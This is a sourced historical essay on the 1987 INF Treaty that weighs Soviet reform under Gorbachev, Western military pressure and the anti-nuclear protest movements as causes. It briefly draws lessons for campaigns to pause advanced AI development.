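# Gorbachev, Western protest and the INF Treaty: who made the agreement possible, and what it implies for AI pause campaigns

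## The missiles, the protests and the treaty, 1977 to 1987

President Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader, General Secretary Mikhail Gorbachev, signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty) in Washington in December 1987. It required the United States and the Soviet Union to give up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. Within three years of its entry into force in June 1988, the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American. The treaty removed a whole class of weapon, whereas earlier nuclear agreements between the two countries had only capped the growth of their arsenals. It also allowed each side to send inspectors to the other's territory to verify compliance. It lasted until August 2019, when the United States withdrew, accusing Russia of violating it.

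The treaty made only a modest cut in nuclear arsenals. *The Reward of a Thing Well Done Is to Have Done It*, Gassert, Geiger and Wentker's introduction to a 2021 volume of essays on the treaty, puts the scrapped missiles at 3 to 4 per cent of the nuclear arsenals of the time. The treaty did not cover missiles launched from aircraft or ships, and it let both sides keep the warheads. Politically, the agreement was still a major surprise. In 1983 millions of people had marched to keep the American missiles out of Western Europe, but the missiles had arrived anyway. Four years later the American and Soviet governments agreed to destroy those missiles and their Soviet counterparts. Historians still disagree about whether Soviet reform, Western firmness or the protests contributed most to the agreement.

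### The missiles and the offer to trade them

The Soviet Union had aimed medium-range missiles at Western Europe for about two decades before the crisis began. The older types, the SS-4 and SS-5, were inaccurate, carried one warhead each and ran on liquid fuel. Crews needed a long time to ready them, so NATO could hope to spot the preparations and strike first. The SS-20, whose first unit became operational in late 1977, carried three accurate warheads. It used solid fuel and travelled by road, so its crew could hide it until they raised it for launch. Its range of 5,000 km was enough to hit most West European capitals from deep inside the Soviet Union, but just below the 5,500 km threshold for an intercontinental missile under SALT II, the 1979 treaty that limited the superpowers' long-range weapons.

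*The Treaty on Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces* (Bohlen, Burns and colleagues, 2012), a history by four former American officials, says Washington did not find the SS-20 particularly threatening because American strategic weapons already offset it. West Germany was alarmed. In a London lecture in October 1977, its chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, warned that the superpowers were settling the balance in long-range weapons while ignoring the missiles that threatened Europe alone. He worried that an American president might not respond to an SS-20 strike on a European ally. The United States had no comparable missile in Europe, so the president could respond only with weapons that invited a Soviet attack on the American mainland.

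NATO's foreign and defence ministers answered on 12 December 1979 with the dual-track decision. The United States would offer Moscow talks on limiting intermediate-range missiles while preparing to station 572 new missiles in West Germany, Britain, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands from 1983. It would go ahead with the deployment unless the talks removed the need. The West German government had insisted that other allies share the risk of hosting them.

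The 572 missiles were of two types. The 108 Pershing IIs, intended for West Germany, were fast and accurate ballistic missiles. American officials gave their range as 1,800 km, while Soviet officials gave it as 2,400 km, which would have put Moscow within reach. The Soviet Union and the Western peace movements put their flight time at five to eight minutes, while NATO's experts put it at 15 to 20. The 464 ground-launched cruise missiles were naval Tomahawks mounted on road vehicles, and worked like small pilotless aircraft. They were much slower than the Pershings but flew farther, on a path that was hard to observe and intercept. These American weapons and the Soviet SS-20s were together known as the Euromissiles.

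Relations between the superpowers then worsened quickly. Soviet troops entered Afghanistan within two weeks of the NATO decision, and formal talks on the Euromissiles did not open until 30 November 1981, in Geneva. Twelve days earlier, Reagan had announced the American position, the zero option, under which the United States would cancel its deployment if the Soviet Union scrapped all its SS-20s, SS-4s and SS-5s. West Germany had long pressed for this idea.

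The Soviet delegation summarily rejected the proposal, which would have required Moscow to give up missiles already in service while the United States gave up only missiles it had not yet deployed. Moscow proposed instead that each side cut its medium-range missiles and aircraft in Europe to 300 by 1990. British and French weapons would count toward the American total, leaving no room for a single Pershing II. According to the Wilson Center's *Whither Pax Atomica?*, many observers thought the White House had wanted a refusal and saw the zero option as a propaganda move to blame Moscow for the deadlock.

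### The movements at their peak

By then opposition to the missiles had grown into the largest wave of protest in Western Europe's postwar history. In April 1980 a group that included the historian E. P. Thompson launched an appeal for European Nuclear Disarmament at the House of Commons in London and in several other capitals. The appeal's pamphlet was titled *No Cruise Missiles, No SS20s*, so at least this wing of the movement wanted the Soviet weapons gone too.

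The American campaign instead demanded a Nuclear Freeze. Randall Forsberg, a young defence researcher, drafted its "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race", which asked both superpowers to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, with verification, as a first step towards reductions. Forsberg and her colleagues kept the demand narrow and bilateral so that people who distrusted the Soviet Union could sign it.

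The Freeze drew its largest crowd on 12 June 1982, when marchers walked from the United Nations to Central Park in New York. The New York Times (1983) cited police figures of more than 500,000. Macmillan's *Calling to Halt*, a history of the campaign, gives about 750,000, and the historian Lawrence Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* gives nearly a million.

That autumn the campaign put the Freeze to voters, and the figures for those votes are much firmer. Wittner counts Freeze measures in ten states, the District of Columbia and 37 cities and counties, covering about a third of the American electorate. The Freeze won in nine of the ten states and in all but three of the localities. Austin Ranney of the American Enterprise Institute published a tally by state. One White House aide sent another a copy in January 1983, and it is now in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Nuclear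 Freeze (5 of 16)* folder. Ranney lists only nine states, probably because he put Montana's vote against basing the MX missile there under a different heading. His figures add up to about 9.9 million votes for the Freeze and 7.0 million against.

| Place (1982) | Share in favour of the Freeze |
|---|---|
| Wisconsin (September) | 75.8% |
| Massachusetts | 73.4% |
| District of Columbia | 69.8% |
| New Jersey | 66.1% |
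| Oregon | 61.5% |
| Rhode Island | 59.3% |
| North Dakota | 58.4% |
| Michigan | 56.6% |
| California | 52.5% |
| Arizona | 40.7% |

These were wide victories, but they did not commit anyone to a freeze. California's measure only required the governor to write to the president. Ranney also found that turnout on the Freeze questions averaged 37.6 per cent, a little below the 40.2 per cent for all the referendums he studied, which suggests that support was broader than it was intense. Support was also conditional. Polls in 1982 and 1983 regularly found around 70 per cent in favour, but in one New York Times/CBS poll the proportions roughly reversed when people were asked about a freeze that would lock in a Soviet advantage.

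Protests in Western Europe peaked in October 1983, weeks before the first missiles were due. On Saturday 22 October more than a million people demonstrated across West Germany, half a million of them in Bonn, according to German History in Documents and Images' *1 Million People Demonstrate against NATO's Dual-Track Decision*. A human chain ran for about 108 km from Ulm to Stuttgart. Time's *A peace movement peacefully masses against missiles* gives a lower West German figure of some 700,000 in four cities, and reports upwards of 200,000 in London the same day. The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief* reported an estimated 500,000 marchers in The Hague and 100,000 across Denmark later that month. The usual worldwide figure for October 1983 is about five million demonstrators. That estimate is Wittner's, as is the highest count for New York, and he is also the leading advocate of the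 view that the protests worked. His totals may be right, but the separate reports from London, The Hague and the West German cities are safer evidence, and they add up to well over a million and a half people that month.

### From deployment to signature

The West German parliament approved the deployment on 22 November 1983, shortly after cruise missiles had reached Britain. The first Pershing IIs arrived in West Germany at once, and the Soviet delegation walked out of the Geneva talks.

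Gorbachev became general secretary in March 1985, the month negotiations resumed. The Soviet side now insisted on what diplomats called the package, in which a settlement on intermediate-range missiles had to come together with one on strategic missiles and with limits on the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's 1983 programme to develop defences against ballistic missiles.

At Reykjavik in October 1986 Gorbachev offered to remove all intermediate-range missiles from Europe, but the summit broke down over SDI. In February 1987 he agreed to settle the missiles separately from SDI. By July he had agreed to eliminate them in Asia too. The two sides also added shorter-range missiles to the ban, and on 8 December he and Reagan signed the treaty.

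### What it would mean for protest to have succeeded

Arguments about whether the protest movements succeeded are often confused because some people have in mind the missile deployment of 1983 and others the treaty of 1987. Success could mean that protest stopped the deployment, got governments to negotiate, or shaped what they agreed.

The immediate demand of the European marches was to stop the deployment of NATO's missiles, but the missiles arrived on schedule. The Freeze campaign also failed to win its demand. The House of Representatives passed a Freeze resolution in the spring of 1983, but the Senate defeated one, and the Reagan administration never negotiated a freeze with Moscow.

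The Netherlands is a partial exception. Its government kept putting off a decision on its 48 cruise missiles, under pressure from a movement that eventually presented the prime minister, Ruud Lubbers, with 3.7 million signatures, a quarter of the Dutch population. The treaty came before the missiles did, and the Netherlands was the one country that escaped them. But protest may not have been the only reason for the delay. In a 2012 interview that informs Never Was' *American Cruise Missiles Divide Europe* (2021), Lubbers recalled that Gorbachev had privately sent him word through the Indian prime minister to stall, because a deal with Reagan was coming. This account rests on one politician's memory after more than 25 years.

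It is harder to judge whether the movements got governments to negotiate. NATO had offered talks in December 1979, before the large marches began, so the offer owed little to them. Public pressure did reach the negotiators later. In mid-1982 the chief American negotiator, Paul Nitze, suggested a compromise to his Soviet counterpart, Yuli Kvitsinsky, during their famous walk in the woods. Each side would keep 75 launchers in Europe, and the United States would give up the Pershing II. Bohlen and colleagues write that Nitze was motivated partly by the efforts of European peace activists. But Washington and Moscow both rejected the compromise, and Bohlen and colleagues conclude that the agitation "had little effect on the course of the negotiation."

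The timing is also a problem for crediting the movements. The talks that produced the treaty began in 1985, when the European campaigns had already lost momentum and the missiles were in place. Supporters of the Western firmness view cite this sequence as evidence. Wittner replies that the pressure had already worked by then, because it had changed Reagan's language and led him to look for a Soviet partner, an account that also fits the timing.

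The terms of the 1987 treaty closely resemble the slogan of 1980, no cruise missiles and no SS-20s. The Wilson Center history says that the European movement saw its aims achieved in the treaty. That is a fair description of the result, but it doesn't establish the cause, since the terms match Reagan's offer of November 1981 at least as closely. To credit the movements with the treaty's content, one has to show that they influenced the people who wrote it, in Washington or in Moscow.

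Historians disagree about whether the marches helped bring the two governments to serious negotiations, and whether they played any part in the decision to eliminate the missiles entirely. No one claims that the marches prevented the missiles from being deployed. Gassert and colleagues report that some scholars see a decisive influence, others attribute the treaty to several causes, and at least one doubts that arguing over who deserves credit for it is very productive.

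The argument matters today for AI pause campaigns, which want laws or treaties to halt or slow the development of the most capable AI systems. Their critics tell them that China will not slow down. If the INF Treaty depended on a change in Moscow that Western protest could not cause, pause campaigns may likewise depend on Chinese signals of restraint that they cannot produce. If the protest movements helped cause that change, or made Western governments more willing to respond to it, pause campaigns have work to do before any such signal comes.

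## The case that Soviet reform made the treaty

### The argument from timing

Reagan faced four Soviet leaders: Leonid Brezhnev, Yuri Andropov, Konstantin Chernenko and Gorbachev. The Oxford political scientist Archie Brown, in *Explaining the Fall of European Communism in 1989* (2009), observes that relations between East and West did not improve until Gorbachev took office. Most of the other possible causes of the treaty were already present under his three predecessors. Neither the American offer of the zero option in 1981 nor the marches and missile deployments of 1983 brought a treaty. By 1986 the marches had shrunk, the offer was almost five years old and Reagan was still president. Only the Soviet leader had changed, and 33 months after taking power he signed a treaty based on the offer his predecessors had refused.

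These dates count against both rival explanations. If mass protest could produce a treaty by itself, it should have done so in 1983 or 1984. Chernenko faced the same pressure from Western missiles and military spending as Gorbachev, but he did not give way. Brown thinks this pressure was counterproductive, because hard-liners in Moscow grew stronger as Cold War tensions rose.

The argument from timing has weaknesses, though. Gorbachev's three predecessors were all ill for much of the time that Reagan dealt with them. "These guys keep dying on me!" Reagan complained. The dates might therefore show only that a treaty needed a Soviet leader healthy enough to negotiate one. Brown replies that the old leaders' rigid policies were as much of an obstacle as their deaths, which is plausible, but the dates alone can't show which mattered more. Moscow had also shown some willingness to negotiate before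 Gorbachev. The Geneva negotiations resumed in the month he took office, so Chernenko's government must already have agreed to them. Reagan had changed too. By Brown's own account, he decided before the end of his first term that it was time to talk. The timing is a good reason to look closely at Gorbachev, but the case for his importance has to rest on what he wanted and what he gave up.

### Why Gorbachev wanted to end the arms race

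Gorbachev had less of a personal stake in the nuclear arsenal than Stalin, Khrushchev or Brezhnev. The historian Vladislav Zubok, in *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning*, contrasts him with those three, who were obsessed with strategic weapons and spent lavishly on the industries that built them. Gorbachev had been a party secretary in a farming region and first dealt with nuclear questions only about five years before he became general secretary.

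Savranskaya and Blanton write in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF* that Gorbachev saw the arms race as a danger to humanity and as ruinous for the Soviet economy. Anatoly Chernyaev, who soon became one of his closest advisers, wrote in his diary in January 1986 that to revive the country, Gorbachev had to free it from the burden of the arms race, and that he could take the risk because "no one will attack us even if we disarm totally."

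The economic motive is only part of the explanation. Other Soviet officials knew about the slowdown and drew different conclusions from it. According to an essay published in Time after Gorbachev's death in 2022, the Defence Ministry was content to answer SDI by building more missiles, which could overwhelm any American shield, but Gorbachev was not. Brown, writing about his own work for the books website Rorotoko, describes the slowdown as only one of several stimuli to reform.

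Chernyaev's remark about the absence of risk points to the second motive. Soviet negotiators traditionally insisted on equal numbers, especially when both sides were making cuts. Savranskaya and Blanton stress that many of the more progressive soldiers and officials shared Gorbachev's wish to stop the arms race but still thought in terms of equal numbers. New thinking, his doctrine that security in the nuclear age must be mutual, let him accept unequal cuts without thinking that he had lost. If the West was not going to attack, a few hundred missiles more or fewer did not matter much, and weapons that frightened Western Europe could leave the Soviet Union less safe by provoking a response.

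Gorbachev used the general secretary's power over appointments to promote people who shared his views. Eduard Shevardnadze became foreign minister, and Chernyaev and Alexander Yakovlev became leading advisers. Yakovlev had spent ten years as ambassador to Canada and, according to Brown, came home in 1983 much more critical of the Soviet system than when he left. Brown argues that new ideas could shape policy only because a leader was willing to act on them and held an office strong enough to impose them.

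The accident at the Chernobyl nuclear power station on 26 April 1986 probably strengthened Gorbachev's conviction that nuclear weapons should be abolished. In a televised address that May, he presented it as a warning of what nuclear war would do. The accident often appears in lists of his motives, but it cannot have started his campaign against nuclear weapons, because he had proposed abolishing them three months before it happened.

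Disarmament was also popular at home. The Soviet Union had lost 27 million people in the Second World War, and Brown argues that relief from the fear of another war mattered even more to Soviet citizens than to Americans. He adds that easing tension in 1987 and 1988 weakened the main obstacles to reform, which were the military industries, the KGB and the party conservatives. Gorbachev could not have counted on this effect, but it gave him good reason to keep going once the negotiations began to succeed.

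### The plan to abolish nuclear weapons

In mid-January 1986 Gorbachev proposed to rid the world of nuclear weapons by 2000, in three stages. First, over five to eight years, the United States and the Soviet Union would halve their strategic weapons and eliminate their medium-range missiles in Europe. From 1990 Britain, France and China would freeze their arsenals, and all the nuclear powers would scrap their tactical weapons and stop testing. From 1995 they would destroy whatever remained. Gorbachev also wanted a ban on weapons in space and strict adherence to the ABM Treaty, the 1972 agreement limiting missile defences.

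Savranskaya and Blanton trace this plan to the General Staff, the central planning body of the Soviet armed forces, and not to Gorbachev's reforming advisers. In the spring of 1985 its chief, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, told the deputy foreign minister, Georgy Kornienko, that a small group of officers was secretly working on a programme of total nuclear disarmament. They had a draft by midsummer but held it back until after Gorbachev's first meeting with Reagan, in Geneva that November. General Nikolai Chervov then took it to Gorbachev, who was on holiday in Crimea. Gorbachev approved it and put it to the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, in early January.

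The officers' interest in abolition came out of more than a decade of study. Soviet and allied war plans assumed that troops could advance through Europe at 150 km a day. General Staff studies of 1968 and 1972 found that troops could not manage even 50 km a day on a nuclear battlefield, and that most would die of radiation poisoning. Nuclear weapons therefore cancelled the Soviet advantage in conventional forces. Party doctrine held that socialism would win any war, so official scenarios still had to end in victory. The planners kept their findings largely to themselves until Gorbachev came to power.

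A general could want nuclear weapons out of Europe without wanting to end the Cold War. Savranskaya and Blanton think Akhromeyev's draft had a fairly transparent purpose, which was to keep the Soviet superiority in conventional forces while removing the Western nuclear weapons that offset it, above all the Pershing II. General Viktor Starodubov, an arms control expert, later recalled Akhromeyev's reasoning that if the Americans did accept, the Soviet side could make full use of its conventional advantage. Gorbachev's spokesman Andrei Grachev wrote that the drafters put the chance of acceptance close to zero and wanted a strong bargaining position and some propaganda points. Both men wrote long afterwards, but they came from opposite camps (Starodubov called his memoir *From Disarmament to Capitulation*), so their agreement is good evidence that the drafters did not expect abolition. Chernyaev,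 who had been so impressed in January 1986, also came to regard the plan as mainly military propaganda.

Gorbachev took the General Staff's plan to abolish nuclear weapons more literally than the General Staff did. He had learned in Geneva that Reagan wanted abolition too, and he thought a bold offer might restart the stalled talks. Grachev adds a tactical reason, that Gorbachev could "trap" his own military into supporting deep cuts by adopting a plan it had written.

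In Washington, too, many of the zero option's first supporters liked it because they were sure Moscow would refuse, according to Jack Matlock, the American ambassador to Moscow from 1987, whom Brown cites. When Moscow accepted, they opposed the INF Treaty. In both capitals, officials had drafted an offer they expected the other side to reject, but their leader was serious about it.

Gorbachev proposed the ambitious plan, but the American reply did much to decide which part of it survived. Gorbachev believed that the West had dismissed his plan as propaganda, but Reagan wrote in his diary that "we'd be hard put to explain how we could turn it down." Most of the allies and much of Reagan's own government objected. His letter of 22 February 1986 took up only the intermediate-range missiles. Savranskaya and Blanton conclude that the INF Treaty was all that the Soviet side could salvage from its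 larger proposal.

### Who gave up what

The strongest evidence for the reform view is the list of Soviet concessions. The National Security Archive (2019), a Washington research organisation that publishes declassified documents, gives the number of missiles each side destroyed.

| Missiles destroyed | Soviet Union | United States | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate-range | 889 | 677 | 212 |
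| Shorter-range | 957 | 169 | 788 |
| Total | 1,846 | 846 | 1,000 |

Nearly four fifths of the famous imbalance in missiles destroyed came from the shorter-range class, which Reagan's original offer had left out. The Soviet Union destroyed more than five times as many of these missiles as the United States. In the intermediate class, which Europeans had argued about since 1977, it destroyed about 30 per cent more.

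Moscow also moved on most of the issues that had blocked an agreement.

| Issue | Earlier Soviet position | Outcome | Who moved, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| British and French weapons | Count them in the Western total | Left out | Moscow, October 1986 |
| Link to SDI and strategic missiles | Settle everything as one package | Separate treaty | Moscow, February 1987 |
| SS-23 Oka | Outside the treaty, as a 400 km missile | All 239 destroyed | Moscow, April 1987 |
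| SS-20s in Asia | Keep them | All destroyed | Moscow, between October 1986 and July 1987 |
| On-site inspection | No intrusive inspection | Inspectors on both sides' territory | Moscow, spring 1987; Washington then narrowed the terms |
| West German Pershing IA missiles | Remove them | Bonn promised to eliminate them | Bonn, August 1987 |

By 1987, Gorbachev was willing to go further on missiles in Asia than the American negotiators were. At Reykjavik in October 1986, the Soviet side accepted deep cuts in Asia and was open to complete elimination. In April 1987, Gorbachev told George Shultz, the American secretary of state, that he would give up both intermediate-range and shorter-range missiles worldwide. Shultz apparently had no authority to accept. Two days later, Shevardnadze complained to the Politburo that the Americans wanted to keep 100 units and opposed a global zero. Gorbachev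 presented the worldwide ban to the Politburo as formal policy only after NATO had endorsed a ban on both classes in June.

Soviet policy on inspection also changed. Earlier Soviet governments had refused to let foreign inspectors into their military sites. Savranskaya and Blanton are inconsistent about who first proposed, in March 1987, that inspections be allowed at any time and place. In one passage they say the Soviets did, and in another that the Americans did and Moscow surprised everyone by accepting. Doug MacEachin, one of the CIA's leading analysts of the Soviet Union, told a closed Senate hearing in December 1988 that the inspections Moscow had accepted were far more intrusive than the Americans were willing to allow (National Security Archive, 2017). His testimony carries weight because he gave it in secret and had no reason to flatter Gorbachev.

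The most painful concession was the Oka, a new mobile missile that the army was proud of. Soviet engineers had tested it to only 400 km, below the treaty's lower limit of 500 km. In April 1987 Shultz insisted on including it and warned that the United States would otherwise have to deploy similar missiles in Europe. Gorbachev and Shevardnadze agreed. They did not invite Akhromeyev, who would normally have attended, until the discussion of shorter-range missiles was over, and the next day's press coverage made it look as though he had been there throughout. The defence minister, Marshal Sergei Sokolov, called the decision a "state crime." In late May, Mathias Rust, a West German amateur pilot, flew a light aircraft through Soviet air defences and landed beside Red Square. The embarrassment gave Gorbachev grounds to replace Sokolov. Even so, it took six months of pressure and threats of party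 discipline to bring the other officers into line, and some never signed the agreement.

Savranskaya and Blanton also found a document that makes this concession look less gratuitous. A background paper for an October 1987 meeting of senior officials put the real range of a modified Oka, the Oka-U, at up to 600 km and advised against telling the Americans. At that range the missile belonged in the treaty, and Shultz had been right to press the point.

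The United States also made concessions. Reagan overruled his defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, who wanted to keep some intermediate-range missiles with non-nuclear warheads. He also privately appealed to Chancellor Helmut Kohl, who then agreed to eliminate West Germany's own Pershing IAs. Most important, Washington destroyed the missiles that most worried Soviet commanders. Gorbachev once described the Pershing IIs as "a gun pressed to our temple." The American missiles could hit Soviet territory within minutes, while the SS-20s could not reach the American mainland. Measured by the threat to each country's territory, the trade was much better for Moscow than the missile totals suggest, and Savranskaya and Blanton say this is why the Soviet military supported the treaty as a whole. Because a more traditional Soviet leader could also have found that trade attractive, the Soviet concessions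 on the Oka missile, missiles in Asia and inspections are better evidence of a change in outlook.

### Would another Soviet leader have signed?

Gorbachev himself mattered only if economic decline and Western strength left Moscow a choice. Brown (2021), in *Mikhail Gorbachev*, flatly rejects the idea that any other Politburo member would have had to begin similar reforms. He looks at the full members who were still alive when Chernenko died on 10 March 1985, since they were the realistic alternatives to Gorbachev. From their memoirs, interviews, statements and actions, he concludes that none would have chosen democratisation or told other nations that they were free to pick their own political system. He grants that the whole Politburo agreed that the country had to get moving again, but this agreement held because it was vague, and it broke down once Gorbachev proposed specific reforms.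 In *The Human Factor* (2020), Brown also disputes the popular view that Western economic and military power left the Soviet Union no choice but to admit defeat.

In *Mikhail S. Gorbachev*, the Berkeley political scientist George Breslauer also treats Gorbachev as an exceptional leader. Breslauer had watched the Brezhnev system for almost two decades, and he recalls that scholars could find out whether it was able to change only after Gorbachev arrived. He is wary of calling Gorbachev "transformational," because the word implies that Gorbachev succeeded in replacing the old system.

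Brown's evidence is persuasive on democracy and Eastern Europe, but a Soviet leader could have kept the one-party state, held on to Poland and still traded SS-20s for Pershings in the INF Treaty. By the summer of 1985, the General Staff had drafted a proposal, not yet seen by Gorbachev, to remove medium-range missiles from Europe. A leader like Viktor Grishin, the conservative head of the Moscow party, might well have put that proposal forward as his own.

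Reagan might not have signed a treaty offered by a different Soviet leader. The Soviet military had accepted the zero option at Reykjavik only as part of a package that included limits on SDI, which Reagan would not consider, and it fought the inclusion of the Oka for months. Gorbachev needed the authority of his office, a new defence minister and considerable secrecy to overcome that resistance, and a leader who shared the generals' outlook would have had no reason to try. Another Politburo member could probably have made an offer on the Euromissiles, but it is much harder to picture one who would have separated them from the package, included the Oka and opened Soviet bases to American inspectors, all within a few months.

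A forecast by Robert Gates, then deputy director of the CIA, provides a rough check on this judgement. Just before the Washington summit, he predicted that Gorbachev would agree only to arms reductions that protected existing Soviet advantages. He was wrong about Gorbachev, but his forecast reflected a senior specialist's considered view of how a Soviet leader would normally behave. The treaty's terms show how far Gorbachev had departed from that pattern.

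On Brown's account, the treaty needed two unusual leaders, Gorbachev and Reagan, to be in office at the same time. Richard Nixon, Henry Kissinger and other self-described realists attacked Reagan for signing, and Brown argues that a president without Reagan's anti-communist record would have found it much harder to pursue the same policy. Western campaigners had no say in whether Gorbachev succeeded Chernenko, just as campaigners for an AI pause have no say in who governs China.

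### Where the ideas and the audience came from

A defender of the movements can accept nearly all of this. The fact that Gorbachev made the decisive concessions does not show where he found the ideas behind them or whom he hoped to impress. A protest movement that lost in 1983 could still have affected the treaty if its arguments had reached the people who later advised him, and the argument from timing cannot rule this out. Zubok puts great weight on Gorbachev's personality and reform programme, but he ranks them as equal to or more important than outside influences such as the anti-nuclear movement, which still gives those influences a real role.

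Gorbachev had a Western audience in mind. When American congressmen visited in April 1986, he asked why they did not test him by accepting his offers if they thought the offers were propaganda. When Yakovlev argued for untying the package in February 1987, he referred to the reform programme's reputation in Europe. In 1988 Georgy Arbatov, who directed the main Soviet institute for the study of the United States, advised Gorbachev that unilateral cuts, such as in tanks, would impress European public opinion. Arbatov's memorandum cannot explain the treaty because he wrote it afterwards, but it suggests that Soviet advisers regularly thought about how their moves would look to the Western public.

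That is not enough to credit the movements with the new thinking. Some of the ideas behind the treaty were older than the marches and came from inside the Soviet Union. By 1972, eight years before the appeal for European Nuclear Disarmament, the General Staff had worked out that nuclear war would make its plans for Europe useless. Some of the Western influence came from the movements' opponents. In March 1987 Margaret Thatcher, whose government had accepted cruise missiles, told Gorbachev that the Soviet forces in Europe frightened people who remembered the invasions of Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. He repeatedly brought up her explanation in Politburo discussions of military doctrine. Historians cannot easily establish how much of the rethinking began in the military, because the General Staff's archives remain closed, leaving them to rely on interviews, memoirs and the files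 of the Soviet Union's former allies.

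## The case that Western missiles forced the Soviet change

George H. W. Bush, Reagan's vice president and successor, ran for re-election in 1992 partly on the claim that the Freeze campaign had been wrong. In his *Remarks Accepting the Presidential Nomination at the Republican National Convention in Houston* (1992), he said his opponents "wanted a nuclear freeze, and we insisted on peace through strength." The Commission on Presidential Debates' *October 15, 1992 Second Half Debate Transcript* (1992) records him arguing on television that Reagan had rightly ignored the Freeze, that peace through strength had worked, and that the Soviet Union no longer existed.

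This view attributes the Soviet change to Western pressure, but it gives the protests no more credit than the reform view does. In *John Lewis Gaddis on Reagan and Gorbachev*, the Cold War historian Gaddis concludes that Reagan, "more than anyone else," made the destruction of the Euromissiles happen. Ronald Granieri, in *It's Only Easy in Retrospect*, calls the treaty a natural culmination of Reagan's defence build-up, though he stresses the surprising mix of beliefs and opportunities behind it. The view's most prominent recent defender is William Inboden, a historian and former National Security Council official who wrote *The Peacemaker*, a history of Reagan's Cold War policy.

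Bush was explaining the end of the Soviet Union, a much larger event than the INF Treaty. A narrower claim is that the missiles NATO deployed in 1983 gave Moscow a reason to trade away its SS-20s. Inboden adds that American pressure helped bring Gorbachev to power. The evidence for the claim about the missiles is much better than the evidence for the claim about Gorbachev's rise.

### What the deployment changed

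Until November 1983, Moscow could hope to keep the American missiles out without giving up all its own. Bohlen and colleagues report that most analysts thought Moscow had little interest in a settlement during the first two years of talks, because it expected public opposition in the five host countries to stop the deployment. In autumn 1983, Moscow offered to cut its warheads by 572 if NATO cancelled all 572 of its missiles. Each SS-20 carried three warheads, so Moscow would have given up about 190 of them and kept the rest.

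After the first Pershings arrived, Moscow walked out of the INF talks, broke off the talks on strategic weapons and threatened countermeasures, but NATO kept deploying on schedule through 1984. By the end of that year Soviet officials were quietly signalling that they wanted to return. In January 1985 Shultz and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, agreed in Geneva to reopen the talks. Gaddis describes Gromyko as returning grudgingly after failing to stop the missiles. Reagan's re-election may also have mattered, since it had ended any hope of dealing with a different president. Chernenko was still general secretary, so Gorbachev's reforms cannot explain the decision to return.

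The deployment also made the zero option a more equal bargain, because Reagan could now offer to scrap working missiles too. The Pershing II mattered most because, by Soviet figures for its range and flight time, it could have hit command centres around Moscow before the leadership could react. Bohlen and colleagues put the western parts of Moscow within its reach even at the shorter range the Americans gave.

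The best evidence that Soviet leaders feared the Pershing II is how they bargained over it. In October 1985 their negotiators suggested that the United States could deploy 100 to 120 cruise missiles for a limited time. In 1986 Soviet officials indicated that they might accept 100 warheads on each side in Europe, as long as none of the American ones were on Pershing IIs. This condition shows that they cared which missiles carried the American warheads, not only how many there were. The offers are stronger evidence than later recollections of fear because Soviet officials made them while they still had something to lose by revealing their priorities.

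Bohlen and colleagues conclude that the Soviet leaders would rather give up all their intermediate-range missiles than face the American ones and have to approve them in a treaty. ADST, a collection of interviews with American diplomats, gives much the same explanation in its introduction to the recollections of Maynard Glitman, the chief American negotiator from 1985.

Inboden overstates how firmly Reagan held out for zero when he says, in his interview with the Hoover Institution, that Reagan held his position and the Soviets moved all the way to it. Washington still preferred zero, but in early 1983 it also offered to let each side keep 450 warheads, and that autumn it lowered the figure to 420. As late as March 1987, its draft treaty allowed each side 100 warheads outside Europe. History News Network's *Did Reagan's Military Build-Up Really Lead to Victory in the Cold War?* goes too far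 the other way when it claims that before March 1985 it was Reagan who "repeatedly blinked," because both of the 1983 offers would still have let NATO deploy missiles.

### The three-year delay

Almost three years passed between the arrival of the first Pershings and Gorbachev's offer at Reykjavik to remove all intermediate-range missiles from Europe. When the talks reopened in March 1985, the Soviet side still insisted on having no American missiles in Europe. Gorbachev made the first large Soviet concession that October, when he declared British and French weapons "off the ledger," though the point was not settled until Reykjavik a year later.

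Inboden thinks Gorbachev had to learn that pressure on the West would not work. In his first months Gorbachev sent more troops to Afghanistan, tried to draw West Germany and Japan away from the United States, and did nothing to reduce the SS-20s. Inboden argues that he made concessions only after running into Reagan's resistance. Gorbachev may well have learned from that resistance, but Chernenko had faced it too and had only reopened the talks. Moscow's wish to be rid of the Western missiles doesn't explain why it became willing to concede so much for their removal in 1986 and 1987.

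### SDI and the cost of competing

Gaddis and Inboden also argue that SDI raised the price of staying in the arms race. Reagan had held a similar view for years. *Reagan Was No Lightweight*, a lecture by Gaddis (2004), quotes his later recollection that "we could outspend them forever." In April 1982, he told the National Security Council that a build-up would help arms control because the Soviets doubted they could keep up, according to the Claremont Review of Books' *We Win, They Lose*. The Pentagon's budget almost doubled between 1980 and 1985.

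SDI threatened to open a new contest in computing, where the Soviet Union was weak. Many American scientists doubted the shield would work. Inboden argues that Gorbachev took it seriously anyway, because he admired American technology and because even an imperfect defence would reduce the value of his large land-based missiles, his one remaining advantage. Anatoly Dobrynin, the long-serving Soviet ambassador in Washington, recalled that the leadership "treated Reagan's statement as a real threat."

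Yet Dobrynin also contradicted the pressure view. Wittner reports in Boston Review that Dobrynin, Gorbachev and Chernyaev all denied that American military might had overawed them, though he does not quote their words. He also disputes how others use remarks made at Princeton in 1993 by Aleksandr Bessmertnykh, a former Soviet foreign minister. They sometimes cite the remarks as proof that the pressure worked, but Wittner says they are more nuanced when read in full.

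Former leaders have a reason to deny that an opponent frightened them into concessions, so records from the time deserve more weight. According to a Der Spiegel extract that National Review reposted, Gorbachev told the Politburo on 8 October 1986, just before the Reykjavik summit, that the arms race was overloading the economy and that they had to make concessions on medium-range missiles. "If they force a second arms race on us, we will be finished," he said. Gromyko replied that they could not reverse course completely, but he admitted that deploying the SS-20 had been a major error in their European policy.

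This is hard to reconcile with the claim that American pressure made no difference. But Gorbachev was also trying to persuade a doubtful colleague, and the economic danger was probably the argument most likely to succeed. In the same discussion he said that they could no longer treat security as a matter of arithmetic, which sums up the new thinking. He could believe both that the country could not afford another arms race and that it did not need one.

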